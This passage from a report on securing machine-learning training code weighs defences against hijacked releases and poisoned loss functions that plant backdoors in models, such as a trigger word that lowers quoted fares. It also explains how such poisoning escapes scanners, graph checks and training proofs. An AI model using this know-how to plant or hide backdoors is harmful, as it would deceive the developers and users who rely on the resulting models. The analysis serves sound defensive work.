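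The usual reply is that security firms scan new releases during the wait, whether or not anyone else installs them. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports that a scanner run on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, with only two false alarms a day.

The reply fails for attacks that scanners cannot recognise. Datadog, which makes such a scanner, notes that these tools detect only signs they have rules for. Four conventional scanners did not flag Li and colleagues' poisoned model code. Early users would be unlikely to notice an altered loss function either, so whether everyone waits makes little difference for poisoned training code.

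Paterson would prefer the registry to hold back every release for a few days. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds new packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. During the delay, the registry could publish the changes, let scanners run and notify the maintainers, who could spot a hijacking because they would know they had not made the release. The delay would also protect people who never configured one themselves. But PyPI has a very small safety team, which would have to manage the delay for about 3.9 million new files a year, according to the 2025 figure in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

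### Controlling who can publish

Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived upload token that thieves stole in March. A project registers one automated workflow with PyPI, and whenever that workflow publishes, PyPI gives it a token that soon expires. A thief who finds the token later cannot use it. Setting this up takes little work, but the project has to use a build service that PyPI supports.

Under trusted publishing, whoever controls the workflow can still publish. IT-Administrator notes that LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing before the October attack. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account, which replaces its first explanation about leaked logs. In May, somebody at the company put a file containing a master key in a public repository. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October the attacker used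 the key to enter an internal system and took a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation. Approval rules blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the release process, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. Two of the malicious Ultralytics releases in 2024 also came through the project's own workflow.

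A signed build record, or attestation, names the repository and workflow that produced a file, and a user's software can compare these with the expected names. In October, the record for LiteLLM's container image named the false repository, according to Help Net Security. The signature was genuine, but software that checked for the correct repository name could have rejected the image.

The JavaScript installer pnpm has a related check, which refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin. In Santos-Grueiro's test, the check flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but none of the LiteLLM or telnyx releases from March, because neither project had published such evidence before. The attackers had enough access to get 15 of the 17 past the check by adding evidence. The check also blocked the latest versions of 1.6 per cent of popular packages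 and 7.6 per cent of recently updated ones, mostly because a maintainer had manually published a legitimate fix for an older version. In samples of regularly updated PyPI packages, only 40 per cent had an attestation on any release.

### A hijacked release and a slow change

The table compares the LiteLLM theft of March 2026 with a slower attack, in which a contributor makes useful changes to a training library for a year and then proposes an altered loss function. A maintainer reads the change and accepts it.

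| Protection | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Altered line accepted into the source |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Stops it for anyone who had pinned an earlier version | Fails at the next update |
| Waiting one day | Stops it, since PyPI removed the releases within three hours | Delays it by a day |
| Trusted publishing | Probably stops it | No effect, because the real workflow publishes the change |
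| Signed build records | No effect, because LiteLLM had no earlier records for comparison | No effect, because the record is accurate |
| The 14-day rule | No effect on new releases | No effect on new releases |

Trusted publishing would probably have prevented this attack, but that isn't certain. The token leaked through a compromised security scanner, which might have used even a short-lived token immediately if it had run in the same job as the upload.

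The best-known slow attack targeted XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. Tanaka and colleagues recount that the attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before planting a backdoor in 2024. An engineer discovered it about five weeks after the first affected release because logins had become slower. Waiting seven days to adopt new versions would not have helped, but many Linux distributions escaped because they adopt them much more slowly. The parallel with poisoned training code is imperfect because part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the source repository.

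### Isolating the training machine

An isolated training machine has no internet connection and holds no passwords or keys beyond those the job needs. Malware like that in the LiteLLM releases could steal little there and could not send it out. Staff have to copy packages and data in by hand or through an internal store, which is slow but routine in many hospitals and banks.

Isolation makes a wide-net attack less worthwhile. Altered code on an isolated machine cannot report where it is running, so the attacker has to find the resulting models some other way. Isolation does not weaken any of the four premises, because the finished model still carries the backdoor or stored records when it leaves the machine.

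### The trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence against their own attack. It lets one expert's reading protect everyone who trains the same model, and it would make ordinary tests less likely to miss the change.

When a framework such as PyTorch computes a loss, it records the operations that led from the weights to the result. Backpropagation works back through this record, called the *computational graph*, to find the gradient. In the taxi firm's first model, the graph has three operations: multiplying the distance by the weight, subtracting the correct fare and squaring the difference. Code that also trains a backdoor has to run the model again on an altered copy of the trip. Its graph therefore contains those three operations twice, plus three more that multiply each loss by its coefficient and add the results.

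The defence works as follows:

1. An expert builds the graph from code that he has checked and confirms that every operation belongs there.
2. The publisher signs the graph and distributes it with the model's code.
3. During training, separate software compares the graph behind each loss with the signed one.
4. If the two differ, the developer stops the run and investigates.

The software has to compare the whole graph at every step, because an attack on only some of the steps can still succeed.

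There is little evidence for this defence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype and showed that the graphs of a clean and a backdoored image model differ, but they don't report detection or false-alarm rates. An expert has to approve a graph for each model design, and approve a new one whenever someone legitimately adds a layer or turns on an option that changes how the framework calculates.

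The defence also assumes that the attacker can alter only the loss computation. Poisoned augmentation code, like that of Rance and colleagues, changes the examples before the model processes them, so the graph could look normal. A stranger who publishes a model with its own code could sign a graph that already includes the harmful operations. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that an attacker would defeat the check if their code could change the model without changing the graph, though they know of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate.

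### Calculating the same thing twice

A developer can also recompute some training steps with an independent implementation. Wen and colleagues' system does this to find accidental errors by comparing gradients after a single step. A developer looking for deliberate changes would have to test steps throughout the run, because some attacks affect only part of it.

Suppose altered code acts on one step in ten, as in the cheaper version of the film-review attack. If the comparison always recognises an altered step, the chance that *k* randomly chosen steps reveal nothing is

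0.9ᵏ

If an attack affects a tenth of the training steps, a check of 44 steps drawn at random from the whole run has about a 1 per cent chance of missing it. The chance is the same if the affected steps are all in the last tenth of the run. The developer should save the batches and weights and repeat the calculation on another machine, where the suspect code cannot interfere.

Recomputing 44 steps out of many thousands takes almost no computing time. Most of the effort goes into writing the second implementation, which takes a few lines for a standard loss but may take an expert weeks for an unusual model design. The method also misses any fault that both implementations share, such as poisoned data-loading code that gives both the same altered examples.

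A less demanding option is to train a small reference model on the same data with separate code, then compare its answers with those of the main model. This would quickly expose the line that halved the taxi fares, but it would rarely expose a backdoor before release. If two clean models would disagree on 5 per cent of 10,000 test inputs anyway, a developer has 500 disagreements to examine, and perhaps none of them involves the trigger.

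The reference model is more useful once the main model is in use. When a passenger writes "heron", the main model quotes a fare 3 euros below the reference model's, and the firm can have a person check any booking with a gap that large. The firm has to run two models and pay for the checks, so this suits a few high-value decisions better than millions of low-value ones. A reference model doesn't protect against leaks, because the main model can still answer the attacker's queries. None of the studies described here tested a reference model against poisoned code.

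### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have also looked for ways to prove that a model came from a particular training process. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues propose that the trainer save the weights at intervals and record which examples were used. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. The verifier can reduce the computation by repeating fewer steps. Other researchers have since found ways to forge such records.

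Cryptographic proofs are harder to forge and do not require the trainer to reveal the data or the weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues describe one in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A verifier can check it in about 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights and batches of 16. At that rate, proving one pass over 50,000 images, or 3,125 steps, would take about 33 days, while ordinary training finishes such a pass in minutes. Newer systems may be faster, but proving would have to speed up enormously before a firm could use it on a large language model.

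Either method shows only that the trainer followed a stated procedure. If that procedure includes the altered loss, an honest user of poisoned code will still produce a valid proof. The proof therefore helps only if someone trustworthy has written or read the procedure. It is more useful to a customer who distrusts the trainer than to a trainer worried about poisoned code.

### Sharing and paying for review

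Shared audits let developers rely on a review of the code that someone else has done. Mozilla released a tool for this, cargo vet, for Rust developers in 2022. An organisation uses it to record that somebody has read one version of a package, or the differences between two versions, and other organisations can import that record. Python has no widely used equivalent.

Auditing only what changed in each update keeps a shared audit affordable. In the earlier example, reading a whole library cost 25,000 dollars and reading a median update cost about 39 dollars, so a year of monthly updates would add less than 500 dollars. A file hash could tie each audit record to an exact file, letting the installer reject anything unaudited. The auditors would have to include someone who can tell whether a loss function calculates the right thing, since an expert in ordinary software flaws may not check this.

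Payments can also give a project a second reviewer. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports two security specialists at the foundation behind PyPI, Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler. They introduced the 14-day rule, so paying two people changed the protection of every project on the registry. A training library with one volunteer might gain even more from a paid colleague, because a second person had handled only about half the changed lines in a median PyPI update. But no study described here measured whether payment increases review, and a trusted contributor can still deceive a paid reviewer.

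AI models could review far more code than people can, but they missed the poisoning in all 30 audits of Li and colleagues' code. False alarms would also be a problem across a whole registry. If a model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of PyPI's 3.9 million new files a year, people would have to examine about 107 files a day. Limiting the review to a few hundred training libraries would make the work manageable, but the model would be no better at recognising a poisoned loss function.

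### Legal duties on suppliers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of software and connected devices they sell in the EU. As adopted, it requires them to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must take due care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not make their products insecure. A company that sells a product containing a model might therefore have to examine the library used to train it, although the act does not mention training code and no court has settled the point.

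That library's developers may have no duties under the act. It exempts open-source software that its makers do not supply as part of a commercial activity, as well as people who only contribute code to somebody else's project. Foundations and similar bodies that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use count as "stewards". They need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines. The foundation behind PyTorch would probably fall into this group. A company that publishes a free library to support a paid service may count as a manufacturer, depending on how it earns money from the library.

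A hospital that trains a model only for its own use does not put a product on the market, so the act does not require it to check the code. But the act lets the European Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which could become a way to fund shared audits.

A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also exempts non-commercial open-source software, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product can be liable if a defect injures someone. Both laws put the pressure on companies that sell products, which have more money for audits than volunteers do. It is too early to know whether those companies will pay people to check training code such as loss functions.

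### The protections compared

| Protection | Premise it weakens | Evidence | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Altered code reaches many developers | Would have stopped the March LiteLLM releases for users who had already pinned | Updates take deliberate work | Files altered before the developer pinned them |
| Waiting | Altered code reaches many developers | Seven days would have stopped 40 of 41 known malicious releases | Slower updates | Changes that nobody detects during the wait |
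| Trusted publishing | Altered code reaches many developers | Removes the type of token stolen in March | Some setting up | Hijacked workflows and accepted changes |
| Signed build records | Altered code reaches many developers | A check on such evidence flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases | Blocks some legitimate fixes | Packages without earlier records, and accepted changes |
| PyPI's 14-day rule | Altered code reaches many developers | Closes a gap with no known attacks | Affects few projects | New releases |
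| Isolated training machine | None | Stops stolen data from leaving over the network | Slower work | Harm that the model carries out |
| Trusted computational graph | Tests miss the change | A prototype | An expert for each model design | Poisoned data loading, and graphs signed by an attacker |
| Recomputing training steps | Tests miss the change | Finds accidental errors; no trial on attacks | A second implementation | Faults common to both implementations |
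| Reference model | Tests miss the change | No direct test | A second model and human checks | Leaks and most backdoors before release |
| Proof of training | Tests miss the change | Works on small models | About 15 minutes a step in a 2024 system | A poisoned procedure |
| Shared audits | Developers do not read the code | In use for Rust packages | Skilled readers for every update | Changes that the auditors cannot judge |
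| Paid maintainers | Developers do not read the code | Indirect | Continuing funds | Trusted contributors who deceive the reviewer |
| AI review | Developers do not read the code | Missed one poisoned program in 30 audits | False alarms | Changes that resemble ordinary research code |
| Legal duties | Developers do not read the code | Too early to tell | Compliance work for sellers | Non-commercial libraries and models for internal use |
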